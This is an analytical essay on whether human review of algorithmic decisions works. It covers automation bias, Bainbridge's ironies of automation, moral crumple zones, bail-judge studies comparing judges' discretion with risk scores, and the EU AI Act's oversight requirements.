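The first premise is easy to grant, so the argument depends mostly on the second, which covers two different failures. People may accept wrong outputs or reject right ones. Green thinks American judges do the latter when they detain defendants whom a tool recommended releasing. Those judges are using their discretion badly, which is almost the opposite of ratifying the tool's recommendations.

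Even accepting a wrong output is not always ratification, because the operator may have checked it and made a mistake. In the London facial recognition trial, which Green cites as a case of police following bad advice, the operators did compare the faces but often got the comparison wrong. Clearer photographs may help operators who check badly, but those who don't check at all need more time or a reason to check.

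### Why operators go along with the machine

Automation bias produces two kinds of error. A doctor makes an error of commission by prescribing what the software recommends despite an allergy in the patient's notes, and an error of omission by missing a dangerous combination of drugs because the software did not flag it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites a systematic review that found that wrong advice from software leads clinicians to make errors of commission. According to Green, experts are susceptible too, and the bias persists despite training and explicit instructions to verify the system's recommendations.

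Complacency is closely related to automation bias. *What's my role?* (2024), which models who is responsible for what in safety-critical systems, describes complacency as trusting an automated system so much that one pays less attention. Roughly, a biased operator sees contrary evidence but gives it too little weight, while a complacent one has stopped looking for it.

Going along with the machine can also be sensible. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019) models a control room whose alarms are far more reliable than the operator's judgement. In this scenario, an operator who wants to keep costs down should always do what the alarm indicates, and therefore contributes nothing.

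A hypothetical example shows how this could happen. Suppose software gets 95 in 100 yes-or-no decisions right, a caseworker working alone gets 80 right, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree about 23 times, and the software will be right in 19 of those cases and the caseworker in four. If she always trusts herself she makes 20 mistakes, and if she always defers she makes five. To make fewer than five, she has to overrule the software in some of the four cases where it is wrong without overruling it in as many of the 19 where it is right. She might manage this if she knows something the software doesn't, perhaps from a telephone call with the claimant, but looking again at the same data probably won't help. Without such knowledge, her best policy is to defer, and her review then provides no safeguard against the software's mistakes.

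Better software does not remove the difficulty. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) lists risks to human autonomy among the systemic risks of general-purpose AI. It also describes the abilities of leading systems as "jagged", since a system may do very well at a hard task and fail at an easier one. This is likely to confuse operators, who will naturally expect a system that has done something difficult to cope with something simple, and may stop checking its work on easier tasks even though it can still fail at them.

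Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote the classic account of why checking is so hard, *Ironies of Automation* (1983), mainly with industrial plants and aircraft in mind. Bainbridge observed that designers who consider operators unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the operator with the tasks they could not work out how to automate. Usually this means watching the system and taking over when it fails.

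People are bad at watching for rare events. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happened on it. Employers sometimes make operators keep a log to keep them alert, but she pointed out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A caseworker reading a file has more to occupy her than someone watching a dial, but if two files in two hundred contain a mistake, she too is looking for something rare.

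Taking over is harder still because unused skills fade. Bainbridge reported a worry that the plants of her day relied on operators who had learned to run them by hand, and that later operators would lack that practice. The most successful systems rarely need anyone to intervene, so they may need the greatest investment in training. In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) direct the same suspicion at the engineers who try to fix such problems, usually with training, procedures, design and more automation.

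Bainbridge thought a worse problem was that employers install a system because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that it is working properly. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". If human judgement was not good enough to make the decisions, it is unclear how the operator can tell which of the system's decisions to accept.

Operators often don't know why the system produced its output. Bainbridge saw that an operator who disagrees with a computer but can't follow its methods has no way to trace the decision back to the point of disagreement. Duke's nurses had this trouble with the sepsis score. Supplying explanations may not help. Green cites experiments in which explanations made people trust recommendations more even when the recommendations were wrong. *Trusting the Tool* adds that explanations do reduce over-reliance when verifying the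 output is easy compared with doing the task alone. A caseworker told that a claim was refused because the claimant earned too much in March can check the March payslip, but she can't easily check a list of 40 weighted factors.

Checking takes time. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran a plant by hand might arrive up to half an hour before a shift to get a feel for the process, whereas someone who has to step in quickly must act on very little information. In an office, the pressure on a reviewer's time comes mostly from the budget. Governments often adopt algorithms partly to cut costs, and a reviewer who studied every file as carefully as before would use up the saving. Bainbridge also mentions an experiment in which operators performed worse with a computer's help because they kept making the decisions themselves and had to check the computer as well. An employer who noticed this would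 be tempted to tell them to stop making the decisions themselves.

Finally, some agencies demand reasons only from operators who disagree. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where software scores reports of child neglect and abuse to help staff decide which to investigate, workers must justify an override in writing and get a supervisor's approval. Green thinks researchers should test whether such rules improve oversight, and they may well discourage careless overrides. But they also make agreeing much easier and less risky than disagreeing, because a worker who accepts a wrong score can point to the score, while one who wrongly overrides it has put her name to a written justification.

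### How a reviewer makes a tool look safer

Green's third premise starts from the reassurance that human oversight offers, and his best example is *State v. Loomis* (2016). Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS at sentencing. The software predicts whether a defendant will be arrested in the next two years. The court knew of the serious concerns people had raised about the tool and ordered that a list of them accompany it, but otherwise trusted judges' discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score.

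Green finds this circular. There is no reason to use a score that isn't allowed to change any sentence, and if it is allowed to, the court should have asked whether it was good enough to do so. A second opinion can be worth having even when it agrees with the first, but only if it could have changed the judge's mind. Austria's employment service has also called its algorithm a "second opinion", while citing its objectivity and precision as reasons to use it.

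A tool can borrow credit from a person who has no influence over it at all. Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser (2019), in *Strange Loops*, separate the question of whether a person really influences a decision from the question of whether a person appears to. Putting the two together gives four possibilities:

| | A person has real influence | No person has real influence |
|---|---|---|
| **A person appears to decide** | Manifest humanity | Skeuomorphic humanity |
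| **No person appears to decide** | Faux automation | Full automation |

A skeuomorph is a feature that has lost its function but remains as decoration, such as the shutter click of a phone camera. In skeuomorphic humanity, the feature kept for appearance may be a person. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues imagine a driver at an American vehicle licensing office whose insurance card is on her phone when the rules require paper. She explains the situation to a clerk who seems able to help but has no authority to make an exception. If she had faced a machine with a red light instead, she would have known sooner that explaining was useless. The harm extends beyond the individual, because citizens who believe that officials are making the decisions will not debate whether to automate them.

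The table fits the licensing clerk better than it fits a caseworker who has full power to reject recommendations but never does. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues accept that real influence comes in degrees. Under the European regulators' guidance they cite, someone who routinely applies a machine's decisions without any actual influence does not count as human involvement. This seems right but is hard to apply. A perfect reviewer of software that is right 95 per cent of the time would agree with it 95 per cent of the time, and so might someone who rejected one file in twenty at random.

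The opposite deception, presenting human work as automated, also happens. Google promoted Duplex, a telephone assistant that books restaurant tables, as an automated system, but told the *New York Times* in 2019 that humans had started about a quarter of its calls and had to step in on about 15 per cent of the rest. Ethnographers complain that this kind of work goes unseen. A company selling automation has reason to hide the human involvement that an agency defending an unpopular algorithm has reason to display.

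### The moral crumple zone

The other half of Green's third premise concerns blame. In the first known American case of its kind, Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a plainly wrong facial recognition match. The companies behind the system blamed the officers who had used it. So did the police chief, who attributed the failure to "a horrible investigation". The force disciplined the detective and his commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time, and the force's leaders had chosen to use it.

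Those officers were in what Madeleine Clare Elish, who also studied Sepsis Watch, calls a moral crumple zone. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the operator of a complex system to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator absorbs the blame for a failure, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the tubes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot could not work without those readings. It disengaged, leaving the pilots to fly without the protections that normally stop them from stalling the aircraft. One of the junior pilots pulled the nose up, probably in panic, although recovering from a stall requires pushing it down.

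The aircraft's design then made things worse. The wings met the air at such a steep angle that the computer treated the reading as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning returned. Neither pilot could feel the other's inputs through the controls, and at one point one was pushing while the other pulled. The aircraft hit the water four minutes and 20 seconds after the tubes froze.

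The official French report listed problems with training and system feedback as well as the crew's mistakes. American news coverage concentrated on the crew. Airbus had already recognised the fault in the tubes and begun replacing them, but nobody had yet replaced the ones on this aircraft. Elish also points to the rules for certifying autopilots, under which an autopilot works correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. Under that definition, only the pilot can have failed when a handover goes wrong.

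Elish argues that the design of the system and the pilots' lack of practice left them poorly placed to recover, though in theory they had enough information and height to do so. She does not claim that they were blameless. The autopilot had disconnected, so they were not ratifying its decisions. In her other main case, the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the operators overrode an automatic system that was working correctly. Misled by their instruments, they thought there was too much water in the system and shut off emergency pumps that had started automatically. Both cases are good evidence about who gets blamed, but they do not help to show that reviewers rubber-stamp a machine's decisions.

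In 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was crossing the road with her bicycle. The car failed to recognise her, and the safety driver, who had been looking down, did not brake in time. Uber had disabled the car's original emergency braking whenever its own software was driving. Within days, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault. Prosecutors later charged the driver with negligent homicide, as *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) recounts. *What's my role?* treats the driver as blameworthy for failing to watch the road, but notes that Uber had underestimated complacency and did not monitor whether she was paying attention. Her job was to watch a system that usually worked, the kind of task Bainbridge had described 35 years earlier.

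An operator in an office is in a similar position when she signs something she could not have checked. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a paper on disaster-management technology, gives the example of an operator who takes the blame for approving a triage category she could not verify.

Moral crumple zones do not always form. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine for cancer, gave several patients massive overdoses, and people blamed the manufacturer. Elish thinks this was partly because the story reached the press only after months of inquiry, and partly because the technicians could not have known anything was wrong.

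Survey respondents also do not always blame the nearest person. Subjects in *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018) gave machine drivers substantial blame, often about as much as human drivers in similar roles. *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026) cites one study in which people held manufacturers and government more responsible when an autonomous vehicle caused a crash than when a human driver did. It cites another in which people held the occupants of fully automated cars partly responsible, although the occupants had no control over the car.

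This counts against the third premise if the premise is about what the public thinks, but less so if it is about employers, prosecutors and lawyers. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) notes that the nearest operator is often the easiest person to sue, whether or not she is the most culpable. Someone unhappy with a benefits decision would normally challenge the agency rather than the caseworker, so a caseworker has more to fear from her managers, as the Detroit detective did.

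### What the critics may have missed

Most objections to Green target his second premise, that people cannot reliably do what oversight demands. One is that much of the evidence comes from simplified tasks. In many experiments on algorithms, members of the public make predictions about strangers from a few facts on a screen. They can't telephone anyone, they have no experience of similar cases, and they face no consequences if they are wrong. Green replies that such experiments offer insight into some of the ways experts behave, and he does not rely on them alone. He also concedes that an evaluation in Allegheny County found staff overriding many of the algorithm's errors. "Cannot" is therefore too strong, though one result does not show that reviewers are generally good at catching errors.

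A second objection is that the premise treats very different jobs as one. A pilot in a stall, a judge with a risk score and a caseworker with a claim form all count as humans in the loop. *Humans in the Loop*, an article on regulating such arrangements, stresses that people might play many different roles in them and urges regulators to choose among those roles deliberately. It also warns against assuming that adding a human to a machine combines the strengths of both.

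The difference matters because it is impossible, or close to it, to check a better predictor by making one's own prediction, which is Bainbridge's "impossible task". But a caseworker does not have to predict better than the software to notice, from reading the names, that it has confused two claimants with the same surname. This objection barely applies to judges using COMPAS, whose task is to weigh a prediction, but it exempts a good deal of ordinary checking from Green's general conclusion.

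Ethnographers would raise a third objection, that critics mistake quiet adaptation for obedience. *What Should an Anthropology of Algorithms Do?* describes people everywhere "making little stitches, tacking software to the social world". An operator who uses a workaround has rejected an output, but the record will show that she agreed with the machine. Very low override counts, like those critics cite from Polish job centres, are therefore weak evidence of ratification. Even Bainbridge knew of a plant where managers had to be present at night to stop the operators from switching the process to manual.

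This weakens the case of critics who infer obedience from override records more than it weakens Green's, which relies heavily on experiments in which researchers knew the right answer and could count the mistakes. It also leaves open whether the night-shift operators' quiet adaptations helped them run the plant well or were just a response to boredom.

Part of Green's case would hold even if all three objections succeeded. If operators caught every false match, police could still use facial recognition to expand surveillance, and Green argues that reliable reviewers would make the system harder to oppose. Whether this is a fault in human oversight depends on what one thinks of the tool. People who want a ban will see it as a fault because it strengthens the argument for keeping facial recognition, while supporters will be glad that police stop fewer innocent passers-by.

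## The view that operators' discretion makes decisions worse

Some critics, mostly psychologists and economists, think that officials disagree with automated scores too often, and usually for bad reasons. They argue that an official who departs from a reasonably good score will on average make the decision less accurate, and may also treat people unequally. Critics of rubber-stamping have the opposite complaint, that reviewers disagree with the machine too rarely. Both complaints can be true of the same office, because a caseworker can accept some of the software's mistakes and also change results it got right.

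### Formulas and experts

The dispute is older than the electronic computer. In 1928 the Illinois parole board published a study of 3,000 offenders by the sociologist Ernest Burgess. For each offender, he counted how many of 21 facts, such as age, type of crime and number of previous offences, were favourable. Three prison psychiatrists who made their own predictions were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole but much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left many cases undecided.

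In a 1954 book, the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared clinical prediction, in which an expert weighs the facts in her head, with statistical prediction, in which a formula always turns the same facts into the same answer. The formula did at least as well in every study, after correcting a statistical error in the one that Meehl had scored for the clinicians. In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl (1996) extended the count to 136 studies of health and human behaviour. The formula was more accurate in 64, the clinicians were more accurate in eight, and the two were about equal in 64. A method counted as more accurate if the difference was roughly 60 per cent correct against 50. The eight exceptions had nothing obvious in common, and the clinicians' experience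 and professional training made little or no difference.

Experts hardly ever beat formulas in these studies, although nearly half ended in ties. This counts against the expectation that a reviewer will improve on a score, especially since most of the studies gave the clinicians more information than the formulas. In one from 1943, college counsellors predicted students' grades from test scores, a personality inventory, an eight-page form and an interview. An equation using only an aptitude test and high school grades did about as well for women and better for men.

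Committees often reply that they use both the equation and their own judgement. Grove and Meehl answer that a dental school must either admit or reject an applicant, so when the equation and the committee disagree, the school can follow only one of them. They do not object to using human judgements as inputs to a formula. A 1941 scale for predicting how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy used 30 ratings, some of them very impressionistic, including whether the patient had an "anal" or an "oral" character. The sum of the ratings predicted the outcome far better than the psychiatrists did at their conference. Among patients who did not improve, the scale was right 85 per cent of the time and the psychiatrists 49 per cent. The psychiatrists seem to have observed patients reasonably well but combined their observations badly.

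### Why inconsistency adds error

One reason for this view is that people given the same facts twice may reach different conclusions. The resulting mistakes do harm even if they go equally in both directions, because they happen to different people and so don't cancel out.

In an invented example, two defendants are awaiting trial. One has a 20 per cent chance of missing court or being rearrested, and the other has a 40 per cent chance. The rule is to detain anyone above 30 per cent. A judge estimates both risks correctly on average, but each estimate is 15 points too high or too low, with equal probability. She therefore puts the safer defendant at 5 or 35 per cent and the riskier one at 25 or 55, and gets each of them wrong half the time. On average she still releases one of the two, as a consistent judge would, but the expected rate of misconduct among those released is 30 per cent instead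 of 20, the same as if she had tossed a coin for each defendant.

The average squared error of an estimate is the square of its bias plus its variance. This judge has no bias, but her variance is 15 squared, or 225. Averaging the estimates of many judges would remove most of this variance, but a defendant normally gets only one judge.

Real judges show signs of the same problem. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews research on risk scores in criminal courts, including a 2018 study of American bail decisions by Kleinberg and colleagues, who trained a machine-learning model to predict misconduct, mainly failure to appear in court. Judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75 per cent almost as often as those with a risk of 48 per cent, and stricter judges jailed additional defendants from across the range of risk instead of starting with the riskiest. In simulations,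 following the model could have cut either crime by up to 24.7 per cent or the number of people jailed by up to 41.9 per cent.

Kleinberg's team also trained a model to predict the judges' decisions, and following its predictions would have reduced crime more than the judges' actual decisions did. Such a model reproduces the judges' habits, including their prejudices, but applies them consistently. The result suggests that much of the judges' error came from inconsistency.

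### Sixty-two bail judges

Kleinberg's simulations compared a new model with decisions judges had already made. The more important question for human oversight is what happens when a judge sees a score and can reject it. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) is the most thorough study of this question. It covers 37,855 bail cases in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States between October 2016 and March 2020.

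The city had developed its own fairly simple points system. It added up points for factors such as age, previous arrests and pending charges, and gave each defendant two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. About 16 per cent of defendants got a 6 on the second score, and the system recommended detaining them. It recommended releasing everyone else, in most cases with regular check-ins. The law allowed judges to consider only these two risks, but they could override the recommendation for any reason.

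The judges did more than ratify the recommendations. They overrode 12 per cent of those to release and 54 per cent of those to detain.

It is hard to measure whether these overrides did any good, partly because a judge may agree with the algorithm about the risk and still override it. She may think that a city should accept more missed court dates in order to jail fewer people. Angelova and colleagues therefore compare each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. If she releases 85 per cent of defendants, they ask how much misconduct there would have been if the city had released the 85 per cent with the lowest scores. A judge who differs from the designers only in being more lenient will match the algorithm on this test. If the defendants she releases commit more misconduct than the algorithm's would have, she is choosing the wrong people to release.

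The comparison runs into the *selective-labels problem*. Nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have missed court if the judge had released him. The algorithm would have released some of the people whom the judge detained, and the outcomes of those releases are unknown. The judge may have detained these people because of something alarming that the score left out. If so, assuming that they would have behaved like released defendants with the same score makes the algorithm look better than it is.

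Angelova and colleagues get round this by using the court's rota, which assigned judges to defendants more or less at random within a given type of shift. Their method has three steps:

1. Take all defendants at or below a particular score. Because of the rota, each judge saw a similar mix of them, but some judges released nearly all and others fewer.
2. Plot each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate of the people she released, fit a line, and read off its value at a release rate of 100 per cent. This estimates how much misconduct there would have been if judges had released everybody in the group.
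3. Repeat this for other cut-off scores, which gives the algorithm's misconduct rate at each release rate, and compare every judge with it.

By this measure, 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, their discretion raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 per cent. An estimated 69 per cent did worse than they would have by choosing whom to release at random. The paper first appeared as a working paper without peer review, but Angelova and colleagues report the same 90–10 split in the version for the *Review of Economic Studies*.

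The finding about random choice is much less certain than the one about the algorithm. Its standard error is 14 points, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 40 per cent to nearly all. It also implies, strangely, that the defendants whom judges jailed would have been less likely to commit misconduct than those they released. Judges released 83 per cent of defendants, and 15.9 per cent of those committed some misconduct. The estimated rate if judges had released everyone is only 14.7 per cent, which puts the rate for those jailed at about 9 per cent. That may be true, but if the 14.7 is too low by two standard errors, the rate for those jailed becomes just over 20 per cent, and the judges no longer appear to do worse than random choice.

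The 90 per cent figure is more robust. It is at least 87 per cent if the line is extended only as far as the most lenient judge, with worst-case and best-case assumptions for the remainder, and 91 per cent if serious crimes count for more than missed appointments. Without the rota, though, the data would barely narrow the estimate, because the most extreme assumptions about the missing outcomes put the share of underperforming judges anywhere between 0 and 98 per cent.

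### The judges who did better

About one judge in ten beat the algorithm. Angelova and colleagues split the judges into two groups by how likely each was to have underperformed. They set a generous threshold for the "high-skill" group, which includes any judge whose estimated probability of underperforming was below 90 per cent. The two groups overrode the algorithm about equally often, and for defendants who were similar on the facts it used, so the better judges were not simply those who overrode it less. The groups did not differ significantly in experience, sex, race or politics, but former police officers were less likely to be in the high-skill group.

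The better and weaker judges differed mostly in how they used facts that the algorithm ignored. Each judge had a report that might mention, for example, that the defendant was homeless or had threatened a witness. The weaker judges were more reluctant to release people with no telephone number or an address in another state, although neither predicted misconduct particularly well. They were more willing to release people with aggravating factors, which did predict it. They also set money bail more often and made less use of conditions such as drug treatment and supervision.

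Unrelated events also affected the weaker judges. Judges sometimes saw a defendant who had been arrested for a serious violent crime while awaiting trial on another charge, usually after a different judge had released him. Over the next four shifts, the weaker judges' release rate for other defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points, while the better judges' rate hardly changed.

Public pressure does not seem to make weak judges good. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that, just before the vote, judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain. They returned to their usual behavior afterwards, and misconduct rates barely changed.

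### Like cases and private policies

Many lawyers would object to officials' adjustments even if they were accurate on average, because the rule of law requires officials to treat like cases alike. The caseworker described earlier spread a claimant's back pay over four months so that the software would approve her claim. Another woman with the same back pay may be refused because her caseworker enters it as a single payment. She can appeal against the refusal, but she can't complain about unequal treatment because she has no way of knowing that another caseworker in the same office would have helped her.

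The political scientist Michael Lipsky argued in *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980) that when many officials do this, their habits effectively become policy for the people they deal with. He was writing about teachers, police officers, welfare workers and others who work directly with the public and develop routines to cope with too many cases and too little time. He blamed working conditions more than the workers. But a legislature has to debate a rule, and a court can strike it down, whereas a caseworker's habit may never be noticed.

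*Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making* (Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar argument to algorithms that help employment services decide which jobseekers should get training. Politicians or managers choose an algorithm to serve some social goal, and caseworkers then make the final decisions. If caseworkers can change whatever they like, whoever chose the algorithm has no control over the result. Limiting the number of changes may not help much. Suppose an office has 1,000 jobseekers, and the algorithm recommends training for 60 people who have been caring for relatives. A rule that caseworkers may override only 5 per cent of recommendations would still allow 50 overrides, enough to take away most of those places. This could happen without any caseworker intending it, since each sees only her own cases. Tschiatschek and colleagues suggest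 that managers might choose the algorithm that does best under the worst overrides the rules permit. They also want caseworkers to know what the algorithm is for.

Discretion has led to unequal treatment in American courts. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) describes a Kentucky risk assessment tool that was meant to get more people released before trial. It did not increase releases overall, and it widened racial disparities because judges ignored lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones. In Virginia, judges varied widely in whether and how they followed a sentencing tool. A 2024 study of that tool by Stevenson and Doleac, as summarised by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, found that Black defendants tended to receive longer sentences when judges departed from its advice.

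Appeal courts have nevertheless treated discretion as the safeguard. Green pairs the *Loomis* case with *Malenchik v. State of Indiana* (2010), in which Indiana's Supreme Court accepted risk scores at sentencing and left trial judges to give them "appropriate weight". If trial judges differ as much as Virginia's did, a defendant's sentence will depend partly on how much weight the assigned judge gives the score.

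The equal-treatment objection is strongest against unrecorded workarounds, since an override with written reasons at least gives a lawyer something to challenge. The objection also doesn't show that officials should defer to just any software. The company behind COMPAS publishes little about how it works, and a policy set by a secret formula is also hard to contest. The people who design the form on which a score appears make policy too, because the presentation can affect decisions. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, reports that adding recommendations to risk predictions changed judges' bail decisions even when the predictions stayed the same.

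### What the score leaves out

Defenders of discretion say that an operator may have information the model lacks. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) gives this as a reason for individual decisions, and adds that someone should be able to override a rule when the data contain errors or a case is unusual. The best bail judges show that such information can help. However, the judges in the study had little chance to gather it. They generally decided from the written report before the hearing, which took place by video and usually lasted less than five minutes. A caseworker who telephones a claimant may learn much more.

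She may also learn nothing useful, like the college counsellors in their interviews. But those counsellors were making forecasts, and we can't use studies that compare forecasts to estimate how often a caseworker spots a simple mix-up, such as the one between the two claimants with the same surname.

Another reply is that officials may have aims that the score omits, which researchers call the *omitted-payoffs problem*. A sentencing judge has to consider what the crime deserves as well as the risk of reoffending, so a sentence that doesn't match the predicted risk may still be reasonable. In Virginia, judges departed from the tool's advice in favour of defendants who were married or employed. Stevenson and Doleac's tentative simulation suggests that always following the tool would have meant shorter sentences, fewer people in prison and slightly more reoffending. Whether the judges' discretion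 made things worse depends on how one weighs people's freedom against a small increase in crime.

This reply is weaker in bail cases, where judges must by law consider only the risk of misconduct. A judge who detains someone for being rude is pursuing an aim she isn't supposed to have. Angelova and colleagues also found much the same pattern within groups of defendants divided by race, age, education and seriousness of charge, so hidden preferences about such groups are an unlikely explanation.

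Even so, the comparison uses a narrow kind of outcome. New arrests depend partly on where the police look. Some offenders are never caught, and some people who are arrested are innocent. If researchers count arrests, an algorithm trained to predict arrests has an advantage over a judge who is trying to predict crime. Missed court dates are a fairer test because they depend less on policing, and Angelova and colleagues got similar results when they used only those.

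The tool may also make worse decisions than the operator. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2025 study by Ben-Michael and colleagues of the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used American bail score based on nine factors. The study used data from the first randomised trial of such a score in court, which covered 1,891 cases. Judges working without the score made fewer mistakes than they would have made by always following its recommendations, which were unnecessarily harsh. Judges who saw the score followed its recommendation 70 per cent of the time, but their error rates were not significantly different from those of judges who did not see it. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), an early analysis of the trial, had also found little overall effect on decisions. These results don't support a ban on overriding the score.

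They do not contradict Angelova and colleagues either, since the judges were in a different city and were compared with a different score. A rule against overrides might well have helped in the mid-Atlantic city and done harm where the trial took place. An agency would have to compare its own tool with its own staff to know whether such a rule would help.

Letting only the good judges use their discretion, and binding the rest to the algorithm, would be difficult because Angelova and colleagues' estimates for individual judges are mostly too imprecise to say reliably which are which, even with hundreds of cases per judge. Restricting discretion by type of decision may be more practical. In 2024 Rambachan reanalysed Kleinberg's data with weaker assumptions about what judges want, and estimated that at least 20 per cent of them made systematic mistakes about risk. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi,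 he found that handing the algorithm only the decisions where such mistakes occur would improve on the judges alone. Whether handing it all of the decisions would also be an improvement depended on how bad one considers it to jail people who would have done nothing wrong.

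## The view that review works when the job is designed for it

Supporters of a fourth view of human oversight accept most of the evidence that reviewers fail, but blame conditions an employer could change, such as too little time, missing information, or a manager who wants the queue cleared. The bail judges whom Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied, for example, had little to go on but a written report. Some may have been bad at judging risk, but few people would have done the job well in those conditions.

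Most of these supporters are psychologists, computer scientists, philosophers and lawyers. They form a fairly small circle, so their agreement counts for less. The Freiburg psychologist Markus Langer, for example, is an author of four of the works discussed below.

### What a reviewer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, take the main aim of oversight to be reducing risk. They argue that a reviewer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions:

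- *Causal power*: she can change the system or what follows from its output. A stop button that doesn't work gives her none, and neither does a right to object if everyone ignores her objections.
- *Epistemic access*: she knows enough to recognise a risk and to choose an action that would reduce it.
- *Self-control*: she can decide on an action and carry it out. An exhausted reviewer may lack this, and so may one whose job is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander.
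- *Fitting intentions*: she wants to reduce the risk, while giving proper weight to other people's interests.

On their account, anyone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for the outcome, so an effective reviewer is someone who is morally responsible and also means well. An operator in one of Elish's moral crumple zones, who could not have known about a failure or prevented it, is therefore not morally responsible for it, even if her name is on the form.

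Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, shows how the conditions apply to a real job. Software compared the income reported by people on benefits with tax records, and discrepancies often led to a debt notice. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, discusses the case in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Staff had the power to override the software and, at least in theory, understood enough to do so. Nothing suggests that they lacked self-control. But internal targets prioritized the number of notices over their accuracy, and many employees processed them without a proper check. The EDPS concludes that fitting intentions were the missing condition.

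This diagnosis is a little too simple. A high enough target also leaves reviewers too little time to look into a case, so epistemic access probably failed as well. And "intentions" makes the problem sound like the staff's fault, when managers had set the targets. An employer can undermine the fourth condition for a whole office, and an ethics course for the staff is unlikely to restore it.

A more general weakness is that the conditions are vague. Sterz and colleagues say a reviewer needs "sufficient" power and "sufficient" knowledge, and they deliberately leave both terms open because a factory robot and a university admissions tool need different kinds of oversight. This is a reasonable choice, but it lets a supporter explain any failure afterwards by saying that some condition was not quite met. The list is therefore better for finding faults in a job than for predicting how many errors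 a reviewer will catch once those faults are fixed. It also leaves Bainbridge's problem unsolved, because it doesn't explain how a judge could tell which predictions are wrong when the system predicts better than the judge does.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, instead define oversight as effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely or less severe. The least demanding way to do this is to take over when the system fails. Detecting errors is harder, and getting the person and the system to do better together than either would alone is hardest. Gaube and colleagues also divide the work among people who check single outputs, people who watch the system's performance over time, and people who enforce the rules.

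### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems. These include AI in products already covered by EU safety law, and systems for sensitive uses such as education, asylum and public services. The European Commission has estimated that high-risk systems make up 5 to 15 per cent of AI systems on the EU market.

Article 14 applies to the provider, the company that develops the system. It must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, it must enable them to:

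- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- stop the system safely.

Article 26 also requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Neither list puts a duty on the reviewer.

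Sterz and colleagues point out that these rules cover power and knowledge fairly well but barely address intentions. Article 14's list also mentions the system's output but not its inputs. A caseworker may understand exactly what a refusal means and still miss that someone typed the March wages twice.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe the AI Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias, and they found no explanation in its drafting history for why it names only automation bias. The Act requires providers to enable reviewers to "remain aware of the possible tendency" to rely too much on the output. A company could easily read this as a duty to print a warning. If Green is right that the bias persists despite training and explicit instructions, a warning will not achieve much.

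The provider also controls only some of the causes of automation bias. It designs the screen, but the deployer decides how many files a reviewer handles in a day, which affects how tired she gets. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a bare notice should not be enough, because Article 14 demands effective oversight, and that deployers should share the duty. This reading is sensible, though the text doesn't clearly require it. They add that too much emphasis on automation bias could lead reviewers to reject good outputs.

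Article 14 will not apply to some systems, because a provider can decide for itself that a system in a sensitive area is not high-risk. One possible ground is that the system is not meant to replace or influence a human assessment without proper review. Staff may follow such a system as readily as any other.

The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet, because an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that the law took effect on 27 July. It moved the duties to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of how people use them, such as to decide on benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

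### Changing the job

One measure employers can take without waiting for the law is to have the reviewer reach her own judgement before she sees the system's output. A judge who sees a high risk score before reading the file is likely to notice the facts that fit it. In a milder version, the reviewer has to think about the case for a set time before her final decision. Research that Sterz and colleagues cite suggests that this delay partly counters the effect of seeing the score first, although people like the system less.

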